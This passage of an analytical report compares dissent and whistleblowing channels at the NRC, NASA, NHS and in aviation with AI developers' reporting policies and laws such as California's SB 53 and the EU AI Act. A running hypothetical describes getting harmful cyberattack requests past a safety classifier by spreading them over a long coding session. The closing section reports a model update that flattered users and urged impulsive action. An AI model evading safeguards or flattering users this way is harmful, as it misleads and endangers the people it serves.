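5. The panel and the employee agree on a written summary of the issues. The panel then examines records, interviews people and reports within 75 business days. It is supposed to ignore the employee's qualifications and motives.
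6. The decision-maker, usually the director of the office that issued the disputed document, has 30 business days to answer in writing with reasons. The panel's recommendations are not binding.
7. An employee who is still dissatisfied has 15 business days to appeal to the agency's executive director for operations or, in some cases, to the commissioners themselves. The goal for an appeal is 77 business days.

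The time goals for the steps leading to a decision total 135 business days, or about six months. An appeal can extend the process to more than ten months. Meanwhile, employees must keep doing their assigned work, even if it is based on the decision they oppose.

In one case, an engineer objected to how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was closing a safety issue about debris that could block a reactor's emergency cooling. The agency received and accepted the filing on October 6, 2008. Eric Leeds, who headed the office that regulates reactors, appointed three panel members on November 4 (Leeds, 2008, *Ad Hoc Review Panel*). The agency lists the panel's report under March 19, 2009, and Leeds's decision under May 27, nearly eight months after the filing. The engineer had appealed by July.

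Leeds both appointed the panel and decided the case, which shows how much the procedure depends on the senior manager in charge. The Union of Concerned Scientists complains in *NRC's Decision Making* that the panel will never have a majority sympathetic to the objector, who can nominate only one of at least three members. But a panel packed with sympathizers would be no fairer. The director's power to reject even a unanimous panel seems a bigger weakness, although the written reasons and the appeal make this harder to do carelessly.

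The procedure also starts late, because it covers only positions the agency has already adopted. Staff asked to approve a draft can formally refuse through a separate procedure called non-concurrence. An engineer who objects to a launch eight days beforehand is closer to the position of someone refusing to approve a draft. Senior NRC managers can act at once on a DPO if the employee convinces them that it reveals an immediate danger.

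### What happened to people who filed

Few employees of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission file a differing professional opinion (DPO). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2014) counted 28 DPOs since 2004, while the agency was making hundreds if not thousands of decisions a year. It had decided 24, and one employee had withdrawn theirs. The agency then surveyed the 12 filers who still worked there, and nine answered. All nine said management had heard their views, and seven said the process had improved the final decision. Six had received an award.

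People who refused to approve drafts reported much worse experiences. In an internal survey described in Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014), 75% of them said they received poor performance reviews afterward and 63% felt excluded from work activities. Only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding.

The agency surveyed only DPO filers who still worked there, so it missed anyone who had left because of bad treatment. Non-concurrence may also cause more friction, because an employee who refuses to approve a draft often holds up the work of a boss and close colleagues. Both groups were small, and people with a grievance may have been more willing to answer.

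The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) includes a longer study of reprisals that complicates the favorable picture of DPO filers' experience. In a survey covering cases closed by the end of 2013, some filers believed that the agency had moved them to another job, excluded them from work or rated them lower. The agency blacked out the percentages, but Lochbaum, a critic of the agency, obtained the missing page. In *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018), he infers from figures such as 11% and 22% that nine people answered. They were probably the same nine who said management had heard them. If so, a person can get a fair hearing on the technical question and still believe that filing hurt them at work. In a second survey, covering 2014 to 2016, every DPO filer who answered reported a negative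 consequence, but there may have been only one.

In 2010, the NRC's inspector general investigated complaints about lowered ratings. In several cases, the rating had dropped in the period right after a non-concurrence, but the inspectors could not establish that the non-concurrence was the reason. This is a common problem with claims of retaliation, because a manager can nearly always find another explanation for a lower rating.

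Among Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff as a whole, fear of speaking up has declined but not disappeared. The agency found that 77% of employees thought it was safe to speak up in 2015, compared with 45% in 1998. Yet about a third thought that using either formal dissent procedure would hurt a person's career, and about half didn't know whether it would. Around 15% were unwilling to use the procedures, and 82% of those, or roughly one employee in eight, cited negative consequences as a reason.

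One in five had also heard, within the past year, of someone who met a negative reaction after raising a differing view. Researchers and regulators call it a chilling effect when people stay silent because of what they saw happen to someone who spoke up, and a rumor can be enough to cause it. Lochbaum quotes the study's estimate that staff may have made only five reports of reprisal in three years, which could mean that reprisals were rare or that people were afraid to report them.

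### A much shorter deadline

The NRC revised both procedures in March 2026. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), the agency now aims to settle a differing professional opinion in 11 to 21 business days instead of 135, and a non-concurrence in 11 to 15 instead of 59. Staff assigned to a case work on nothing else until it is done. A new screening tool ranks objections by safety significance, and the agency spends more effort on the higher-ranked ones. Staff use the two procedures at most about ten times a year.

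Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that the agency had been slow and that many of the disputes were not very significant for safety. In two trials, both non-concurrences, the agency finished in an average of 7.5 business days. Congress had asked that delays be proportionate to the importance of the objection, and an executive order had called for a more efficient agency. E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence* describes the order as part of a broader White House effort to control the NRC and speed up nuclear construction.

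A quick answer is worth more to an objector because the agency can still use it, but 11 business days would still be too long for an engineer with eight days left. The screening tool is less of a worry for people who repeat an earlier objection than for those who raise a new one, since the agency also declines to reopen issues it has already settled. A more basic problem is that someone must judge how much an objection matters before anyone has examined it fully, and the two sides often disagree about exactly that. Managers at NASA's Marshall center did not classify damage to Challenger's seals as an anomaly, so they might have ranked the seals low if they had used a similar tool.

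### NASA's second line of authority

After the Columbia accident, NASA gave some senior specialists, called technical authorities, responsibility for technical standards and independence from project managers. NASA (2013) traces both this role and its protection of dissent to the findings of the board that investigated the accident. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) lists three types of technical authority: engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medicine.

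NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describes one line of authority for the managers who must meet a project's budget and schedule and another for the technical authorities, with both lines ending at NASA's Administrator. If a project manager and a technical authority disagree, the dispute goes up both lines, one level at a time. Under the rules in NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, which date from around 2007, a technical authority's ruling on its own requirements bound the project. The project's managers could ask for a higher review, but could not overrule the technical authority themselves.

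At NASA, anyone who thinks a decision is bad for the agency, and important enough for higher management to review, can file a formal dissent. The technical authorities guide it through the process, and it can go as high as the Administrator. NASA called this a "dissenting opinion" until 2020. Its safety organization has also had the power to suspend work, which NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* (2007) treats separately.

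Under such a structure, the engineer with the faulty classifier would need to persuade a specialist whose job doesn't depend on the launch date, rather than the head of the launch. If the specialist agreed, the launch team would have to win the argument at a higher level before going ahead. But the specialist, not the engineer, has the power to stop the project, so an engineer who can't convince the specialist is no better off.

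NASA's *Dissenting Opinions* acknowledges the need for formal dissent channels, citing accidents in which people had "technically sound differing views that were never heard by decision-makers". There is much less evidence on how well these channels work. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, compared the NRC's procedures with those of other organizations and found that NASA's only performance measures were questions in its safety culture surveys.

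### Guardians in England's hospitals

Hospitals and other health organizations in England's National Health Service (NHS) appoint Freedom to Speak Up Guardians to support staff who raise concerns. Staff can go to a guardian when they don't want to take a concern to their manager or have already tried. Guardians listen, advise and pass concerns on, but can't order anyone to act. *Highest numbers of speaking up cases raised with Freedom to Speak Up* (2024), from the National Guardian's Office, the national body that supported guardians, counted more than 1,200 of them.

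The National Guardian's Office's *Freedom to Speak Up Case Data* (2026) gives these figures, for years that end in March:

| Year | Cases | About patient safety or quality | Reporting detriment | Would speak up again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017/18 | 7,087 | 32.0% | 5.1% | – |
| 2018/19 | 12,244 | 28.8% | 4.6% | – |
| 2019/20 | 16,199 | 23.0% | 3.4% | 85.3% |
| 2020/21 | 20,388 | 18.0% | 3.1% | 84.6% |
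| 2021/22 | 20,362 | 18.8% | 4.2% | 85.3% |
| 2022/23 | 25,209 | 19.4% | 4.0% | 83.2% |
| 2023/24 | 32,167 | 18.7% | 4.0% | 79.8% |
| 2024/25 | 38,158 | 17.8% | 2.9% | 79.6% |
| 2025/26 | 37,770 | 17.5% | 2.9% | 75.9% |

The NHS calls bad treatment for speaking up "detriment." The Independent gives examples from guardians' reports in which colleagues ostracized people who had spoken up, managers gave them bad shifts or passed them over for promotion, and some had to move to another team.

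The number of cases has grown more than fivefold, but most are not about patients. Patient safety cases almost tripled, from 2,266 to 6,618, while complaints about colleagues' behavior and staff wellbeing grew much faster. A channel open to every kind of complaint may receive mostly workplace disputes, which matter but need different expertise from safety concerns.

The detriment rate of 2.9% may well understate the problem. Guardians record what workers tell them, so they can miss a promotion that someone loses a year later. People who expected the worst retaliation may never have gone to a guardian. In addition, 12.4% of last year's cases were anonymous, which makes it hard to learn how they turned out.

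Only about a quarter of cases include an answer to "would you speak up again?" Last year, just 2.8% said no, about the same as six years earlier. The share saying yes fell mostly because more people said they didn't know, up from 6.5% to 14.3%. This looks more like people still waiting to see whether anything would happen than like punishment. It is consistent with the National Guardian's Office's *Speaking Up annual data report published* (2025), which warned of declining confidence that organizations would address concerns.

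Little independent evaluation of guardians exists. GSL's *Turning data into intelligence*, which appears to come from a company that provides guardian services, cites only one systematic study of the role, which found "wide variability" in how hospitals had set it up and funded it. GSL also complains that nobody collects national data on cases that guardians settle without escalating, such as those that end in a conversation with a line manager. If so, the national figures leave out much of what guardians achieve. A review by the National Guardian's Office itself found that temporary workers felt largely excluded.

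The National Guardian's Office is closing, but the guardians will remain. In May 2026, its *Annual Report 2025/26 laid before Parliament* (2026) announced that the report would be the office's last. A government-commissioned review of patient safety had recommended the closure. Hospitals and other providers are taking over the office's responsibilities, NHS England is combining some of the office's functions with other work on staff voice, and the health care inspectorate will provide oversight. A guardian whose hospital ignores a concern will therefore no longer have a national body devoted to the role.

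### What pilots get for reporting

Guardians try to keep people who report problems from losing anything by it, and American aviation also gives them something in return. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the industry's regulator, since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others report errors and hazards, including their own mistakes. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it learns.

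The FAA may not use these reports to punish the people who sent them, except in cases of accidents and crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, such as from a radar record, a pilot who filed a report within ten days can usually still avoid a fine or license suspension, though the FAA may record the violation. To qualify, the violation must be unintentional, involve no crime or accident, and be the pilot's first in five years. NASA returns a dated slip from the report, which serves as proof of filing.

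Sending the report to an agency that can't punish the pilot lowers *r*, and the waiver adds a benefit that doesn't depend on *p*. A pilot who thinks the FAA will never fix a confusing runway sign still has a reason to report misreading it. This could help with the problem in Park's experiment, where students were less willing to report a fault in their own software than one in a supplier's.

The exchange works because pilots fear a penalty that the regulator can waive. An engineer who finds a weakness in someone else's classifier has broken no rule, so they gain nothing from a waiver. ASRS is also designed to find patterns across many flights, which makes it poorly suited to grounding a particular plane at short notice.

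### More reports, fewer lawsuits

Companies often treat hotline reports as a sign of trouble. In an article reposted by the hotline vendor NAVEX Global (2018), two accounting researchers describe leadership teams that said their goal was to receive no reports. The researchers point out that a company can easily achieve this by not telling anyone about the hotline.

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analyzed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 companies listed on US stock exchanges, using some 15 years of anonymized records from NAVEX. They compared how actively each company's employees used its reporting system with the company's later legal and financial record. Companies with more active use tended to have fewer significant lawsuits, smaller settlements and higher profits relative to assets, according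 to a summary on JD Supra, a legal news site.

Companies with more reports had fewer lawsuits, even though more misconduct should increase both. This suggests that a lack of reports often means that employees are staying silent about problems. In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, Stubben and Welch (2018) interpret a high number of reports as a sign that management is trying to deal with problems early.

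This still doesn't prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits. The companies with more active systems were also older and more profitable, and the same competent managers might have promoted the hotline, trained supervisors well and hired good lawyers. Controlling for age and profits would help with those two differences but not with unmeasured ones like management quality. Proving it would take something like a trial in which randomly chosen companies began promoting their hotlines before others did.

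The study is also only loosely comparable to a dispute over a launch, because the largest group of reports concerned human resources, according to JD Supra. Lawsuits are a poor measure of technical safety too, because a company may avoid being sued over a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. The finding gives managers a good reason not to treat an absence of reports as good news, but it doesn't show how many safety objections they should expect.

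### Whether channels are for show

A cynic would say that organizations set up these channels to look good, and that managers use them to avoid listening, telling engineers to file a form instead of discussing their objections before a launch. The Project On Government Oversight found that many federal employees considered dissent channels a waste of time and feared retaliation for using them, and it found few public examples of dissent that had changed a policy. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC and Safety Culture* reports that one NRC employee told a focus group that there was an unwritten policy against refusing to approve drafts.

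Defenders can reply that the best results never enter the statistics. The NRC expects its staff to talk before they file, and Harrison notes that nobody can count the disagreements they settle that way. Even an unused procedure may encourage those conversations. Suppose that hearing an engineer out takes a manager one day, while answering a formal filing takes ten. If an engineer who is dismissed will file with probability *s*, dismissal takes 10*s* days of the manager's time on average, so listening saves time whenever *s* is above 0.1.

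The fear found in the NRC's surveys does extra damage here, because the manager can safely ignore engineers who are so afraid that *s* drops to 0.05. A low number of filings can therefore be a good or a bad sign, as with the hospital error counts, and Harrison rejects the number as a measure of whether the procedure works. The NRC's new deadlines could also have an unintended effect. If a filing takes up only two days of the manager's time, listening saves time only when *s* is above 0.5.

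Managers and staff who spoke to Harrison largely agreed that the NRC would keep its dissent procedures even if they never changed a decision, because employees should be able to state a differing view formally and get an answer. A written answer also lets an engineer see which argument the decision-maker relied on and check it against what happens later.

Publishing the answers gives other staff that chance too. The NRC releases summaries of its DPO decisions and may release the main records if the filer asks. Harrison reports that survey results at the US Food and Drug Administration's drug center improved after the agency made differing opinions much more visible. Staff who can read how earlier objections were resolved don't have to rely on rumor when they estimate *p* and *r*.

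## The channels and legal protections open to AI developers' staff

AI developers' channels for dissent are much newer than those in nuclear power or spaceflight. OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, and lawmakers in California and the European Union have since added legal protections. Most of these channels and laws work best for reporting a broken rule. The engineer who got harmful requests past a classifier eight days before launch has none to report, because the team ran every test it had promised.

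### Two kinds of report at OpenAI

The current version of OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, dated January 12 (OpenAI, 2026), separates misconduct from what it calls AI safety concerns. Misconduct mostly means breaking the law or company policy. A safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. OpenAI's examples include gaps in the launch process and insufficient protection against known risks, so the engineer's finding easily fits the definition. Anyone who works for OpenAI, including interns and contractors, may report.

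OpenAI prefers that staff first raise safety concerns in ordinary discussion with colleagues, because judging them takes a lot of context. But staff can go to the Compliance team at any time, or use the Integrity Line, a reporting service that Compliance manages. The line, which OpenAI (2026) says it introduced in April 2024, accepts anonymous reports. OpenAI promises that it cannot see metadata that might identify the sender, and Compliance can ask follow-up questions through the line without learning who is answering.

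Anonymity probably protects people less in a technical dispute than in a complaint about something like expense fraud. If only three people at the company have tried spreading an attack over a long coding session, a report describing that method narrows the possible sources to those three. The engineer could leave out the details, but Compliance would then have little to check.

OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days, but it sets no such deadlines for safety concerns. Compliance discusses a safety concern with experts and tries to find out whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may conclude that they are, or take the matter to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI stresses that this review is not a formal investigation.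 Compliance tells an anonymous reporter when the review is over, but OpenAI does not promise to explain the result.

The review is therefore more about whether an objection reached the right people than about whether it is correct. This would help an engineer whose manager had deleted the finding from the review document, but it would do less for one whose launch lead had read the finding and dismissed it, because Compliance could truthfully conclude that an informed person had made the decision. The policy also gives Compliance no power to postpone a launch, so the engineer would get a delay only if, within eight days, Compliance passed the concern to leadership and leadership acted on it.

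OpenAI bans retaliation, including subtle forms such as deliberately isolating someone who raised a concern, but its definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management". The two can be hard to tell apart. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, inspectors could not establish why some objectors' ratings had dropped.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, had criticized OpenAI's 2024 policy in detail. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that the new version at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before assigning a misconduct report and may notify the board's audit committee, but the policy still has no separate procedure for accusations against executives. It also gives staff no way to appeal.

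AIWI also doubts that employees could enforce OpenAI's promises in court. American technology companies usually hire people "at will", meaning they can dismiss them for almost any reason the law doesn't forbid. Unless a contract or a law makes the ban on retaliation binding, an engineer who loses their job may be unable to rely on it.

### Anthropic's channel for breaches of its own policy

In December 2025, Anthropic published a policy on reporting noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that it covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and that Anthropic handled other misconduct under policies it had not published. Employees and board members can report under the new policy. AIWI thought that research partners and organizations that evaluate Anthropic's models probably could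 too, but was still trying to clarify this.

People can report anonymously to Anthropic through software from NAVEX, the company whose hotline records Stubben and Welch studied. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer or, if they concern that officer's behavior, to Anthropic's president. This exception could matter quite often, because the officer is one of the two people who decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. An engineer who believes such a decision broke the policy would be accusing the person who normally receives reports.

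The gap in the classifier is not obviously a breach of the policy, so the engineer may need another channel. Anthropic's transparency page, last updated in July 2026, lists two others: an emergency system for incidents involving harmful use of its services, and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. The forum seems the natural place for the engineer's finding, though a request to hold a launch is not quite a suggestion for improvement. Anthropic describes only the channel for policy breaches as anonymous.

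Staff may have more options than the published documents show. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, that its whistleblowing policy also covers credible safety concerns that break no specific rule. Outsiders can't check how this works in practice. Anthropic has promised to monitor compliance with the published policy through internal and external reviews, and AIWI called it the first frontier developer to publicly commit to this.

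### What other developers disclose

The Future of Life Institute collected these answers from four developers in late 2025, before OpenAI revised its policy:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers safety concerns that break no specific policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Covers pressure to suppress safety concerns | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Specific technical measures to protect anonymity | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
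| Deadline for a final outcome | None | No answer | 90 days | None |

These are the companies' own descriptions, and some of the answers were easy to give. All four, for instance, said their whistleblowing staff can investigate senior managers without anyone's approval.

Google DeepMind described the most generous deadlines, saying it acknowledges a report within seven days, gives an update within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90. If it misses a deadline, the employee may take the matter higher in the company or to a regulator. This helps in a long dispute, but the engineer's model would have been on the market for almost three months by day 90. The engineer would have had no case under xAI's whistleblowing policy, which covered only violations of laws and regulations.

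Google pointed to its public code of conduct, but the Future of Life Institute did not count this as a public whistleblowing policy. Meta's code of conduct mentions a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy", but the institute could not find a public copy. The institute also found no public policy for the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai. AIWI later reviewed the disclosed channels of seven frontier developers in *AI labs' internal channels* and reported that they varied widely in scope, protection against retaliation and independence.

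When AIWI asked AI companies to publish their policies in 2025, one of them sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information, which did not name the company. The Information also reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets.

Even a published policy doesn't show how well a reporting channel works. AIWI's *AI Companies* found that no major AI developer published figures such as the number of reports it received or the share of reporters who later left. England's hospitals have published comparable figures for years. Without such figures, an engineer at an AI developer has to rely on gossip to estimate the chance that a report will change anything.

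### California's SB 53

The law can raise or lower *r*, depending on whom the engineer tells. AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, that suggest telling the employer is riskier. About 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers had first reported inside their company, but 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had done so. If both figures described the same group of people, those who reported internally first would have suffered retaliation about six times as often as the rest. That estimate is probably too high, because the groups differ. Part of the gap also exists because a company can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

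Federal law doesn't always protect people who report only to their employer. The Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty* that the anti-retaliation provisions of Dodd-Frank, a 2010 financial reform law, cover only people who have also gone to the SEC. California therefore filled a gap when it protected internal reports about AI.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

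SB 53 bars a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" who discloses certain dangers or violations to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a supervisor, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. It also bars the developer from using contracts to prevent such disclosures. The employee must have reasonable cause for the belief but is protected even if it turns out to be wrong.

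The engineer counts as a covered employee only if they are responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible. An engineer who tests safeguards would probably qualify, but a product engineer who found the same flaw by chance might not. The product engineer would still have California's older protection for employees who report violations of the law. AIWI notes that OpenAI's policy lets all staff use its anonymous channel, which suggests that the company interprets the term broadly.

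The danger itself has to be very large. It must come from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of three kinds:

- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
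- The model carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as theft, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition weakens the engineer's case even if the possible damage is huge. The flaw lets a customer get help with a cyberattack by splitting up the request, so a human is directing the attack. A court could well decide that this direction is meaningful human supervision, in which case the danger would not count. The engineer would have a better argument if the model could carry out most of the attack by itself, as Astra can with the right tools. The question of supervision would not arise if the classifier had been meant to block help with biological weapons.

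The engineer could instead report a violation of SB 53. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, but the engineer's team did everything the framework required. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. If managers read the engineer's results and then publish a system card at launch that describes the classifier as reliable, the engineer may have a violation to report, provided the risk is catastrophic in the legal sense. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

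Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53. An employee could therefore report a breach of the scaling policy through Anthropic's own channel, but the breach would not necessarily violate California law.

Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), says the company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and response. The company must also share the disclosures and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the sharing requirement does not apply to that person, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law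 Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*.

The right to monthly updates is stronger than what most employees have, since it obliges a company to keep responding. But an engineer who reports a concern eight days before a launch could receive the first update three weeks after it, and the directors might learn of the report even later. AIWI found that OpenAI's published policy doesn't commit the company to monthly updates or quarterly reports, although it may provide both in practice.

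Reporting to the state wouldn't necessarily be faster. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in unless someone has broken the law. California's emergency services office, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make a developer change course. The penalty for violating the whistleblower protections is $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. That is very little money for a frontier developer, though an employee who sues successfully can also recover legal fees.

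From January 2027, the Attorney General will publish an annual anonymized summary of covered employees' reports, according to PolicyRisk. The summaries should give the public its first official figures on such reports. A low number will be as hard to interpret as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's few dissent filings, and it could also mean that few staff qualify as covered employees.

### Reporting a breach of European law

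The EU's Whistleblowing Directive protects people who report breaches of many European laws, including the AI Act since August 2, 2026. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, had already opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches anonymously in November 2025.

In the European appendix to its policy, OpenAI acknowledges several rights that its American staff do not have. Protection extends to former employees, job applicants and suppliers, among others. A good-faith report can qualify even if it is unclear whether the company has broken the law. The law also protects people who go to the press if they reported the problem and nobody took appropriate action in time, if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or if they fear that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or destroyed evidence.

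An engineer in a European office would probably have a stronger case than one in California. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The engineer could argue that launching with a known hole in the classifier violates this duty, and would not have to show that the attack would happen without human supervision. An engineer in San Francisco could presumably send the AI Office the same report, but could not count on European law to prevent a dismissal.

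According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, August 2026), the European Commission can now also restrict a model's access to the European market. California's authorities have no equivalent power. A report in Europe could therefore delay a release in principle, but the Commission would have to understand the evidence and act on it within eight days.

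### The federal bill

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Federal law mostly protects people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, and a gap in an AI safeguard usually isn't one of them. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* to change this.

The bill would protect employees who warn Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. A worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back and receive double the lost pay. The engineer would qualify much more easily than under SB 53, because the bill covers a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. The engineer would still need a reasonable basis for believing the danger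 was that serious. A few dozen successful attacks on a cybersecurity safeguard might be enough, especially if a colleague had repeated them.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that the standard is not unusually broad, since federal whistleblower law has used it for decades. Koch is one of AIWI's leaders, so the paper isn't neutral, but the comparison with California's threshold of 50 casualties is accurate.

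The bill was still in committee in June 2026. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. As of August, none of these protections had become law. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September.

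Congress could also weaken the protections that already exist. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would let the federal government block a model and would also override state AI laws. The blocking power could finally let engineers quickly warn someone outside the company who can stop a launch. But if the override covered SB 53's whistleblower rules and Congress did not replace them, engineers would have less protection when they gave such a warning.

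### Evaluators and auditors inside the companies

Since October, some outside evaluators have had enough access to AI developers to hear staff objections before a launch. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, now have access similar to its employees'. The company compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

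These evaluators could solve one of the engineer's biggest problems, which is finding someone who understands the evidence and has no stake in the launch date. An evaluator could repeat the coding sessions in an afternoon. If the company launched anyway, the evaluator could publish the finding, which would give managers a reason to take it seriously before the launch.

The engineer is less clearly protected when starting the conversation. SB 53 protects disclosures to government authorities and to certain people within the company, but not to a private evaluator. OpenAI's policy protects reports to outside authorities such as regulators and Congress, but lists unauthorized disclosure to third parties as misconduct. An engineer is presumably safe answering an evaluator's question within the agreed scope, but may not be safe volunteering a worry about a different model unless the company has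 authorized it. If AIWI is right about who may use Anthropic's channel, METR's staff might also be able to report a breach of the scaling policy themselves if they heard about one.

A company could remove most of this uncertainty by telling all staff in writing that they may discuss any model privately with the evaluators. Bank examiners have another advantage over METR, because they work for a regulator that can order a bank to change, while METR has to rely on persuasion and publicity.

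The federal government has also asked for internal safety teams and outside auditors. Lau and colleagues report that on September 29, 2026, the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord on frontier model safety with President Trump, who had called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" earlier that month. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up the teams and hire the auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

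Another internal safety team may change little at a company that already has several, unless it has the authority to delay a launch. Auditors could be more useful, depending on what they examine. If they only compare a company's records with its promises, they can confirm that a team ran every test it was supposed to run, but they won't learn about a test that should have been planned and wasn't. To hear about that, they would have to interview staff in confidence.

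## When an objection is heard and when it is overruled

Channels and legal protections can bring an objection to someone with the power to delay a launch, but that person still has to decide whether to believe it. Suppose the head of the launch has read and understood the engineer's message about the classifier and has eight days to act. The outcome now depends on the launch head's judgment. Researchers have studied how people judge warnings much less than they have studied the silence of people who never gave one.

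### Turning a deaf ear

Keil and Robey coined the term "deaf effect" in 2001 for cases in which a person or an organization fails to act on a report of a major problem in a project. Auditors of software projects had described a number of such cases to them, but Keil and Robey did not try to explain the effect. *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (Cuellar, Keil and Johnson, 2006) describes a role-playing experiment to find an explanation, which varied the credibility of an auditor who reported bad news about a project. Participants found the report more relevant when the auditor was more credible, and those who found it relevant were more willing to give up a failing plan. The auditor's gender also affected how relevant the report seemed.

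*A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response* (Cuellar, 2007) describes a further experiment with 105 undergraduates. Each played a project leader who had just received a report of serious problems with a new system that management wanted in use. The students could go ahead or hold the system for more testing. This experiment also varied whether reporting such problems was part of the reporter's job. The reporter's credibility and job role both affected how relevant the report seemed, as did the risk students saw in the project. This perceived risk and the students' appetite for risk also affected the decision directly.

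Cuellar (2009) found in *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting* that decision-makers who distrust the messenger and think failure unlikely tend to treat bad news as irrelevant, and so ignore or overrule it. They are more likely to do this if they overestimate their control or see their workplace as highly political. In *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation*, Lee, Cuellar and colleagues (2014) found that men saw less risk than women and were more likely to ignore bad news.

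The participants were mostly students making imaginary decisions, with no customers waiting. The researchers also wrote the scenarios so that the project really was in trouble, so ignoring the warning was always a mistake. A real launch lead doesn't know whether a warning is right and has too many messages to check them all, so they can reasonably give more weight to people who have been right before.

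An objector's credibility can be a poor guide to whether a particular finding is sound. If a product engineer happens to find the hole in the classifier, the failed sessions are as worrying as if a member of the safeguards team had found them, but the experiments suggest that the product engineer will get less attention. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tries to prevent this by telling its review panels to ignore an objector's qualifications and motives. A launch lead could do something similar by having somebody repeat the sessions before asking who ran them.

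### The update that felt "slightly off"

In April 2025, OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, despite doubts among its testers. It withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of the decision. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

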